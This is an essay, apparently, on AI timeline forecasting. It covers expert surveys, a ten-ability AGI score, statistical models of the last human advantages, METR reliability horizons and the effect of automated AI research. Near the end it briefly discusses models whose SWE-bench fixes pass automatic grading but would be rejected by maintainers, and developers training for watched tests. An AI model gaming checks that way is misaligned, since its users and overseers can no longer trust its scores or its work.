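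Much of the difference from Hanson's survey comes from how long respondents had worked in the field. Hanson asked only people with about 20 years' experience. In the 2016 survey, the answers of researchers with less than 10 years' experience implied a median of 24 years remaining from 2020. The median was 86 years for those with at least 10 years' experience and 142 years for the eight people with at least 20.

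This could happen even if everyone judged their field correctly. Suppose a field covered 5 per cent of the way between 1996 and 2011, then another 10 per cent by 2016. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen 15 points of progress in 20 years, or 0.75 points a year, and expects the remaining 85 points to take 113 years. One who joined in 2011 has seen 2 points a year and expects the remaining 85 to take 43 years. The newcomer's estimate is better if the recent pace continues, but the veteran's is better if the last five years were unusual. AI Impacts adds that newcomers may overrate recent progress.

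Experience doesn't explain the whole gap, since 142 years is still much less than 372. But for someone with exactly 20 years in the field, 142 years corresponds to an answer of about 12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in Hanson's survey. With groups of only eight and about 15 people, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. The later survey also left out researchers outside machine learning, who might have been working on the slower problems.

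The 2016 survey also asked directly when there would be a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence, and one version of the question gave the same median date, 2056. This agreement isn't strong evidence for either method, because the same people answered both questions and other versions gave less consistent answers. The respondents' shorter-term forecasts were not very accurate. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives them a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

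### How the old answers turned out

Cardie's answer, given in 2013, is the easiest to check. If natural language processing had covered 20 per cent of the way in 20 years, it should reach human level 80 years later, in 2093. At that pace it would have been about a third of the way there by 2025, when *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, judged against a well-educated adult. The tests don't cover the whole field, and they include simple tasks such as finding the warranty period in a document. Even so, the topics they miss would have to make up two thirds of the field for the estimate to hold.

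Mitchell's estimate of 5 per cent implied only another 3.5 points of progress by 2026. Her research on analogy used puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Language models now solve most such puzzles, so by that measure her field has moved much faster. Mitchell might reject the measure, since she doesn't accept good test results as proof of intelligence. We can't estimate what fraction of the way the field has come unless we agree on what human-level analogy is.

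The forecast for language failed because the pace of progress changed. Asking about acceleration was sensible but gave no warning. Everyone who answered in 2012 reported steady progress, just as the boom in neural networks began.

A straight-line estimate can be badly wrong when whatever drives the progress grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 10 per cent interest, $1,000 takes 48 years to become $100,000, which is a tenth of the way to $1 million. The formula then predicts that the rest will take more than 430 years, but it takes only 24.

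Computing power grew roughly a thousandfold every 20 years during the decades that Hanson's experts were judging. Another 380 years at that rate would multiply it by 10⁵⁷, which is physically impossible. For a 380-year forecast to be right, progress would therefore have to continue at its old pace long after growth in computing power had slowed. That could happen if insights matter much more than hardware, but the last decade gives little evidence that they do.

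Measuring progress by computing power instead of years would have improved at least one of the old forecasts. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that the largest models had come to use one to ten billion times as much computation as the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012. A billionfold increase is about as much growth as in three of Hanson's 20-year periods. If each period's worth of growth brings the same progress as before, Cardie's field gains another 60 points to reach 80 per cent, much closer to what happened, while Mitchell's reaches only 20 per cent. The comparison is rough because the largest models also grew by taking a bigger share of spending.

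Erdil and Besiroglu reject Hanson's style of extrapolation and prefer to count major capabilities, such as playing complex games, using language and reasoning. They think a new one has arrived about every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of computation. If three are still missing, such as staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and fully combining sight, sound and text, they would take nine years at the first rate and nine more orders of magnitude of computation at the second. Erdil and Besiroglu think the world can afford only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI takes up a sizeable share of its economic output. The same count can therefore give a date in the 2030s or a much later one.

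Estimates can also be too early, because people discover how much "human level" includes only as AI gets closer to it. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the finish line recedes almost as quickly as AI approaches it. If researchers think they are 40 per cent of the way and then find that the goal is twice as large, they are only 20 per cent of the way. Hanson's rule of keeping a field's old definition stops this from distorting the fraction, but the resulting date is for reaching the old goal.

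### The ten-ability AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of these problems by defining AGI in advance, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To score systems against this definition, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how results on different mental tests correlate. They score a system out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities from the theory, leaving out physical ones such as touch, and count a total of 100 as AGI.

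Graders score a model by hand on a list of tasks, using the best tests available at the time, so two people could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* lists an earlier score for GPT-5, 58 instead of 57.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, released about 29 months later in August 2025, scored 30 points higher. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 41 months, which puts AGI in January 2029. The last column of the table is based on a separate straight line for each ability.

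| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | January 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | already there |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | already there |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | October 2032 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | never |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | never |
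| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | March 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | March 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **January 2029** |

The only ability on which both models scored zero was storing long-term memories, which includes recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and applying a format agreed earlier in the week. Both models could retrieve ideas fluently but scored none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. On speed, they earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a mouse.

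In August 2026, the score's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the original scores. On the straight line, the best model would score about 72 in early October 2026. Progress has continued, with the best score on the capabilities index of the research organisation Epoch AI rising from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026. But that index has no human-level mark, so we can't use it to calculate a fraction.

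### Why a line through the average misleads

The forecast of January 2029 depends on progress moving from one ability to another. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from mathematics and from reading and writing, which now have full marks and can't add more. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in the three abilities in which it gained nothing. If every ability kept improving at its own pace, the total would be about 74 in January 2029 and would stop rising at 77 in 2032.

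We might not notice the problem for some time. A developer could gain 20 points without improving memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which would keep the total on its straight line until March 2027. Until then, the forecast would look accurate to anyone watching only the total.

The remaining abilities are also likely to be harder than those already gained, since developers tend to solve easier problems first. Suppose nine of the ten abilities take three months each and the last takes ten years. After 27 months the score is 90, and a straight-line extrapolation predicts AGI in another three months. The mistake isn't visible in the total score because easy and hard abilities earn the same number of points.

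However, a forecast of "never" is no more reliable than one of 2029. An ability can stay at zero for years and then improve quickly. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the benchmark's unfamiliar games. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. A zero can also reflect one company's choices. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Anthropic's models already made up facts far less often than GPT-5 did.

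Adam Khoja, who helped to create the score, and Laura Hiscott went through the missing points one ability at a time, which is a better way to forecast than extrapolating the total score. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, OpenAI's best score rose from 43.8 per cent in May 2024 to 70.8 per cent in August 2025, while people averaged 88.9 per cent. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close this gap and most of the others, but they thought long-term memory needed a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave even odds of a public model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028. Such a model couldn't score zero on any ability, but it could still lack nearly half of the points for long-term memory.

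Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn about the total and recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system that scored 90 but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise reads their definition as requiring human level across the whole profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with people on a different set of abilities.

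Another option is an average that penalises weak abilities more heavily. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses

AGIₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *n* is the number of abilities and *s*ᵢ is the score for ability *i*, as a percentage of full marks. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the lowest scores matter more. Fourati averages the results for *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100 in 2036, seven years later than the line through the ordinary average, although the models and test results are almost exactly the same.

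This line isn't reliable either. If GPT-5's score for storing long-term memories rose from zero to 30 per cent, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but Fourati's measure would jump from 24 to about 55. The size of the jump also depends on how zeros are handled. When *p* is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability scores zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, and gets 16 for GPT-5. Replacing them with 0.1 per cent of full marks would have given about 31.

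People who favour the modular route might object that the score measures the wrong thing. Engineers already make up for poor long-term memory by giving a model more text to read at once or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses, partly because rereading weeks of records takes a lot of computation and is unreliable. But they don't object to modules in principle, and they suggest that long-term memory might come from a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A customer may not care whether a system remembers last week's instructions through its weights or through good notes. If graders had given GPT-5 half the points for long-term memory because it could use a notebook, its total would have been 62, and the straight line would reach 100 in March 2028, ten months sooner.

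## How long the last human advantages could hold out

Projecting AI's average performance forward in a straight line can't show when AI will catch up with people on its weakest ability. If AGI means matching people at every cognitive ability, it arrives only when AI matches them at the last one. That can happen long after AI has matched people at the others, even if no ability is unusually hard.

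### The latest of many dates

Suppose people still beat machines at 100 abilities, and AI matches people at each one independently, after a random wait averaging 5 years. The waits follow an exponential distribution, as the decay times of radioactive atoms do, so an ability that AI hasn't matched after ten years is as likely to be matched in the next month as it was in the first.

While all 100 abilities remain, the first one falls after an average of 5/100 of a year, or about 18 days. When 50 remain, the next takes 5/50 of a year, about five weeks. The last one takes the full 5 years. Adding up these waits gives the average time until *k* of *n* abilities have fallen:

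*m* × (Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ),

where *m* is the mean wait and Hₙ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, with H₀ = 0. Half of the abilities have fallen after 3.4 years, 90 after 11.3 and all 100 after 25.9. The last ten therefore take 14.6 years, longer than the first ninety, although nothing distinguishes them except bad luck.

The chance that AI has matched every human ability by time *t* is (1 − e^(−*t*/*m*))ⁿ. It reaches 10 per cent after 19 years and 90 per cent after 34, so even someone who knew the model was exactly right could not predict the date of AGI to within a decade.

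The result also depends on how finely we divide cognitive work. With 1,000 abilities instead of 100, AI matches people at 90 per cent of them after 11.5 years, almost the same as before, but takes 37.4 years to match them at all 1,000. Nobody knows the correct number of abilities, if there is one. A forecast for "90 per cent of tasks" can therefore be fairly precise, while a forecast for "every task" depends partly on an arbitrary choice about what counts as a task.

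Independence is the least realistic assumption, because one advance can improve many abilities. The table shows how the average waits change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | First 90 fall after | All 100 fall after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent waits, mean 5 years | 11.3 years | 25.9 years |
| Ten groups of ten, each group falling together | 9.6 years | 14.6 years |
| Independent waits, plus one breakthrough that closes every remaining gap and takes 10 years on average | 6.7 years | 9.1 years |
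| Independent waits that cluster around 5 years (normal distribution, standard deviation 1 year) | 6.2 years | 7.5 years |
| Independent waits, but three abilities have a mean of 50 years | 12.4 years | 92 years |

The breakthrough in the third row might be a method that lets AI learn any job as a person does. It shortens the tail greatly, even though it arrives later than a typical ability. The fourth row describes steady progress on every ability at once, with some slightly behind others. In the last row, three hard abilities delay the end by 66 years but delay the first ninety abilities by only about one year, so people watching the early progress would have almost no warning of the long delay.

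Evidence from office work gives some support to the rows with shorter tails. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what jobs involve. If AI gained abilities one at a time, it would jump from poor to good on small sets of tasks while its performance on the others stayed the same. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of this and concluded that AI mostly improves continuously and broadly. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they calculate that by 2030 the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a just sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time.

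However, Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could attempt. Because progress was broad across those tasks, the waits for AI to do different kinds of ordinary text work are unlikely to be independent of one another, but there could still be a few very hard abilities elsewhere.

### Crossing the human range

In the model, AI overtakes all humans at a given ability at the same moment. In practice, AI passes beginners first and champions last, and forecasters have disagreed about how long that takes.

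Yudkowsky expected AI to move quickly from average human ability to Einstein's. He argued that human brains differ so little from one another, compared with how much they differ from the brains of mice or chimpanzees, that the distance from an average person to Einstein should be tiny next to the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee. On this view, Scott Alexander wrote in his Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. The board game Go seemed to support this. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat the world champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

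Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked at longer records and found the opposite. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015), she reported that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, and that backgammon programs took about two decades to make similar progress. Go programs had also improved gradually before their sudden success. Grace thought a system that combined many narrow skills, each crossing the human range slowly and at a different time, probably wouldn't improve much faster overall.

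One possible reason AI crosses the human range slowly is that even a single skill has parts that lag behind the rest. Alexander suggests that a self-driving car can have superhuman reflexes and never get lost, yet cope badly with ice or with an animal running into the road. Its average performance then stays within the human range for years, although hardly any of its component skills are at human level. He still found it odd that the average falls within the human range so often.

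Another objection, from a reader of Grace's post, is that a chess champion differs from a beginner mainly in having trained for decades, so the forty years may reflect how much training improves play much more than the range of human intelligence. On this view, a general system that learned chess as efficiently as a talented child could go from beginner to champion much faster.

Grace herself gave a reason to expect general AI to be faster, based on Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. Doubling a chess program's hardware added 30 to 60 points. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that doubling a human brain would add 300 points. A weak player and a world champion are about 2,000 points apart, a gap that would take 33 to 67 doublings at the program's rate but only about 7 at the brain's. She called the correlations behind the 300-point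 estimate problematic, and we shouldn't rely on them much.

AI has progressed faster on recent benchmarks than it did in chess. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in early 2026. Its successor Fable 5 scored 88 per cent by June. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose about as fast between March and September.

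The contrast with chess arises partly from comparing the whole rise of chess programs with a short part of AI's rise in mathematics. Over forty years, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year. At that pace, a program would take about 15 years to go from scoring 10 per cent against a fixed opponent to scoring 90 per cent, a gain of 763 points. The comparable change on FrontierMath took about half a year, still about thirty times faster.

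Few people can solve any of FrontierMath's hardest problems, so a model's score on them doesn't show its progress from novice to expert. Developers also know which tests the public watches, and may train for them. Even if AI now crosses the human range in months once it starts improving at a task, that improvement can start late. If AI made no progress on an ability until 2045, humans would still keep their advantage in it for about two decades, however quickly AI improved afterwards.

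### Reliable enough to leave alone

Matching people at a task includes matching their reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, shows how much this matters by estimating the length of task a model can complete at two levels of reliability. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length it is expected to complete four times in five. Most of the tasks are in programming, machine learning or computer security.

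In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results, and two points determine the whole curve. If *h*₅₀ and *h*₈₀ are the two horizons, the horizon for success rate *p* is

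*h*ₚ = *h*₅₀ × (*h*₈₀/*h*₅₀)^(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / ln 4).

For 99 per cent success the exponent is 3.31, and Opus 4.5's horizon shrinks to about 7 seconds.

The 7-second figure is only illustrative. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could change the result. METR has also corrected its calculations since December. But the formula shows why a system can impress people with five-hour projects and still need supervision on five-minute ones.

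The need for high reliability may cause a delay of only a few years. METR expects time horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at other levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 7 months since 2019, and perhaps every 4 months in 2024. On the fitted curve, the 99 per cent horizon would need about 11 doublings to grow from 7 seconds to the 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That would take a little under four years if it doubled every 4 months, and six and a half years if it doubled every 7.

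The same calculation works for fields where AI is behind, as long as the horizon there is already growing. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a thousandth as long as in software is ten doublings behind, which would take 40 to 70 months to make up.

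Failures also aren't spread evenly over tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the first third in advance could already have left those tasks to the model, so part of the reliability tail comes from not knowing where a system is reliable.

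These measurements are becoming less certain as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, METR's researchers still described capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

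### Rare cases

Driving is made up of short, easy tasks, but there are very many unusual ones. In 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while at a skill level between the worst and best human drivers. Companies such as Waymo have since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though within limited service areas.

The formula for the 100 abilities also describes how a fleet of cars encounters rare events. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event on the roads, and each occurs once every 10 million miles on average. A car then encounters one of them about every 1,000 miles. After 10 million miles, the fleet has still not encountered 37 per cent of the kinds. After 50 million, about 67 kinds remain, and the fleet needs an average of 98 million miles to encounter them all, so about half of the driving goes to finding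 those last 67.

People can respond sensibly to events on the road that they have never seen before. A driver who has never seen a sofa fall off a lorry still brakes, because she knows what heavy objects do. A system that is good at applying what it knows to new situations can likewise handle most rare events without having seen them, whereas a system that needs an example of each has to drive far enough to encounter them all. Rare cases are therefore a good test of whether a machine has a general ability or a large collection of specific ones.

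Proving that the tail of rare failures has gone also takes time. If human drivers have a fatal crash once every 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet has to cover about 300 million miles without one before we can be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe. Each major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles. The last human advantage in driving could disappear a year or more before anyone can show that it has.

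### What people still do better

By late 2026, the main advantages that researchers and commentators still claimed for people were continual learning, long-term memory, physical skill and dependable judgement over long projects.

Continual learning means acquiring lasting new skills during use, without further training by the developer. METR's time horizons mostly don't measure it. The people METR hires to time its tasks are skilled but new to the project, so a 2-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in 2 hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work as an experienced employee would, and a model would need continual learning to gain what that employee has learned on the job. Testing this directly is also difficult, because measuring how well a model learns a job over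 six months takes six months, and by then the developer has usually replaced the model.

GPT-5 scored zero on one ability in the ten-ability test of 2025, storing long-term memories, and the test's creators have not published a newer score. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander writes that learning and memory could delay AGI if workarounds such as notes are not enough. Other possible delays he considers include a shortage of computing power around 2028 and slower improvement near the top of the human range, where AI has fewer examples to learn from.

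Physical skill doesn't count towards AGI if the term covers only cognitive tasks, but it affects when machines could do every job. The newest figure from a working factory comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which reports that robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96 per cent of the time when sorting parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Even at that rate, a line that sorted 10,000 parts a day would need somebody to deal with 400 mistakes.

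General models are also getting better at controlling robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap with robot hardware, and that it had improved even on robotics tasks it was never trained for. Anthropic also says the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a simulated robot doesn't have to deal with worn grippers or greasy parts. If the claims are right, though, physical skill may come more from a general model than from a separate robotics module, and this human advantage would have the same causes as the others.

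Judgement over long projects is harder to score because a long project rarely has a single correct answer. METR has tried to measure it with the expenditure horizon, which compares what a person and an AI agent must spend to get the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below the horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work and cost around $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that failed.

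Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. Their estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. People still had the advantage on larger budgets, at least in this one contest and against models that companies had replaced by November. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and doubling it would make the agents look considerably better.

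Most long projects are also messier than this contest, where a clock shows who is winning. Lee points out that in a real workplace it may not be clear what needs doing, goals change, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. Messy work also gives developers less to train on and less to measure, which is a reason to expect this advantage to be among the last to go.

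The four advantages overlap. An employee's judgement about a two-year project depends on remembering what happened in the first year and having learned from it. A single advance that removed the human advantages in learning and memory might also remove much of the advantage in judgement, as in the third row of the table of waits.

### How much of the tail forecasts include

Forecasters often use the same word for quite different amounts of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the April and May 2026 views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading venues, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how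 AI will progress in 2026* reports the median answer from participants in its forecasting survey for 2025, while Alexander's dates are one person's opinion.

| Forecasters | What AI must be able to do | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project survey | Beat people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
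| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Stricter definitions do not have later dates, as they would if forecasters agreed about progress and differed only in definitions. The earliest date is for one of the strictest definitions, which covers every cognitive task. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a date about two decades later, even though its definition leaves people a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The choice of forecasters evidently affects the date more than the definition does. People who choose to take part in a survey about rapid AI progress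 probably expect more of it than the average researcher does, although AI Futures Project notes that its forecasters were about right on benchmark scores in 2025.

The panel's definition is also more demanding than "90 per cent" suggests. It applies to every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one to meet the standard. It limits the cost of running the system to five times the cost of human labour, and AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agree that it has. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI on this definition before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it does arrive. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so it would reach 62.5 per cent in about 2057.

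The institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, so both groups expect about twenty years between that milestone and AGI. In that time AI would have to master the remaining work, from tasks with messy goals to occupations with little training data. The panel may have placed the start of this period too late, though. Experts expected models to reach 80 per cent success on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview managed 3.1-hour tasks at that rate in May, before the survey had closed.

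AI Impacts' survey provides another comparison within a group, with a stranger result. Researchers estimated when machines could do every task, and when they could do every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers put it 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large and suggests that the definitions and wording may explain part of it.

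Thinking about a real occupation may remind people of its awkward parts, such as a nurse's frightened patient or a broken lift, whereas the phrase "every task" might make them picture writing code and translating letters. If so, the date for tasks leaves out much of the tail, even though the question's wording includes all of it, and 2098 is nearer to what researchers believe about the last human advantages. People may also answer questions about whole occupations by imagining how slowly employers and regulators change, which the question does not ask about.

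The choice between the two dates affects how the public understands the survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* re-analysed the survey's 2023 edition and found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. It recommends combining the answers into a single estimate, so that nobody can select the date they prefer.

The newer survey is already dated, because AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but the 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered in December 2024. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the authors think the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their researchers now publish less. The date for tasks moved from 2059 in the 2022 edition to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in this one, so a survey today might well give an even earlier date.

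Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, while only 5 per cent of US workers expect this of their own jobs. Yet 39 per cent of US adults think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Many Americans therefore seem to expect AI to be capable of such a discovery before it can do most of their own work.

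Anthropic's staff know more about the models than other workers do, but less about those workers' jobs. They also work in a field where AI is unusually strong, so their experience may be a poor guide to nursing or plumbing. However, workers who have used only ordinary chatbots can easily underestimate what the next few models will do, just as most forecasters have underestimated new models in the past few years.

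All these dates also depend on progress continuing at roughly the pace the forecasters expected. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a capabilities index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If every remaining wait in the model of 100 abilities shrank by that factor, the last ten abilities would take 7.7 years instead of 14.6.

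## Whether automated AI research would shorten the wait

The fall from 14.6 years to 7.7 assumes that faster research brings all ten of the last abilities forward equally. People who expect AGI soon often expect a larger effect, because they think that once AI can do AI research, all the other abilities will arrive sooner and the long tail in the model of waiting times will turn out to be short.

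### AI research as a set of tasks

Drexler argued in 2019 that ordinary automation would speed up AI research, because AI gradually takes over human tasks and makes them faster, including the research tasks that people still do. This had begun by 2017, with programs that searched for better network designs and better rules for adjusting a network during training.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually imagined a single agent rewriting itself. Drexler thought such an agent would be harder to build than a set of separate services and would bring no advantage. Designing chips, writing benchmarks and improving training algorithms depend on each other only loosely, so a different service could do each. These services might produce a general agent, but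 they wouldn't need one to keep improving. The process Drexler described is closer to Hanson's community of toolmakers than to Yudkowsky's self-improving machine, although Drexler saw no obvious limit to its speed.

The argument gives a reason to expect research to speed up, but no estimate of how much. Suppose AI learns to do 90 days of a 100-day research project instantly. The project still takes 10 days, so it goes only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Drexler expected people to go on supplying the fundamental innovations for some time. He also left application development out of the fast loop of automated research, because it needs guidance from users. Training methods could therefore improve very quickly while a system that can do a particular job still takes years to develop.

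### Speeding up all ten abilities or only seven

In the model, if the waits for the last ten abilities are independent and average 5 years each, AI takes 14.6 years to acquire all ten. If automated research makes work on all ten four times faster, this drops to 3.7 years.

Suppose instead that automated research speeds up only seven of the ten modules. Finishing the other three takes 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 9.2 years on average. The average wait for all ten is slightly longer, 9.4 years, because one of the seven occasionally comes last.

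| Effect of automated research | Average wait for all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6 years |
| All ten abilities four times as fast | 3.7 years |
| Nine four times as fast, one unchanged | 6.1 years |
| Seven four times as fast, three unchanged | 9.4 years |
| Seven four times as fast, three 1.5 times as fast | 6.5 years |

Once research on the seven abilities is four times as fast, making it a thousand times as fast would save only about two more months. Making research on the other three 1.5 times as fast would save almost three years. So how much automated research shortens the tail depends mainly on how much it speeds up work on the abilities it helps least.

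That in turn depends on why AI lacks those abilities. Faster research should help if nobody has found the right training method, but it may not help much if the method exists and there is nothing to train on.

### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a lack of practice is the obstacle in most fields. AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, hoping that a system good at those will soon produce everything else. Reed doubts this, because models seem to become good at what they get to practise. Programmers have put an enormous amount of code on the internet, but for most jobs the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game that Claude can write about convincingly but doesn't play very well. He compares training on descriptions to learning chess from commentary instead of from games.

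One answer is that better algorithms will learn more from each example. If a job needs 10,000 examples and has 1,000, a tenfold improvement makes it learnable. Reed replies that greater efficiency doesn't help when a job has no examples.

A company could also try to simulate the job, but then it has to know whether success in the simulation predicts success in the real job. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. Coding is one of the easiest fields to grade, so simulations of management or diplomacy will probably be less reliable. Some of the information a simulation would need also doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows what diners will order from a new restaurant menu until they order.

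Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects this to happen with researchers, human or artificial, who can only aim for test scores. The scores would rise as if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were close, but the systems would do much worse outside the laboratory.

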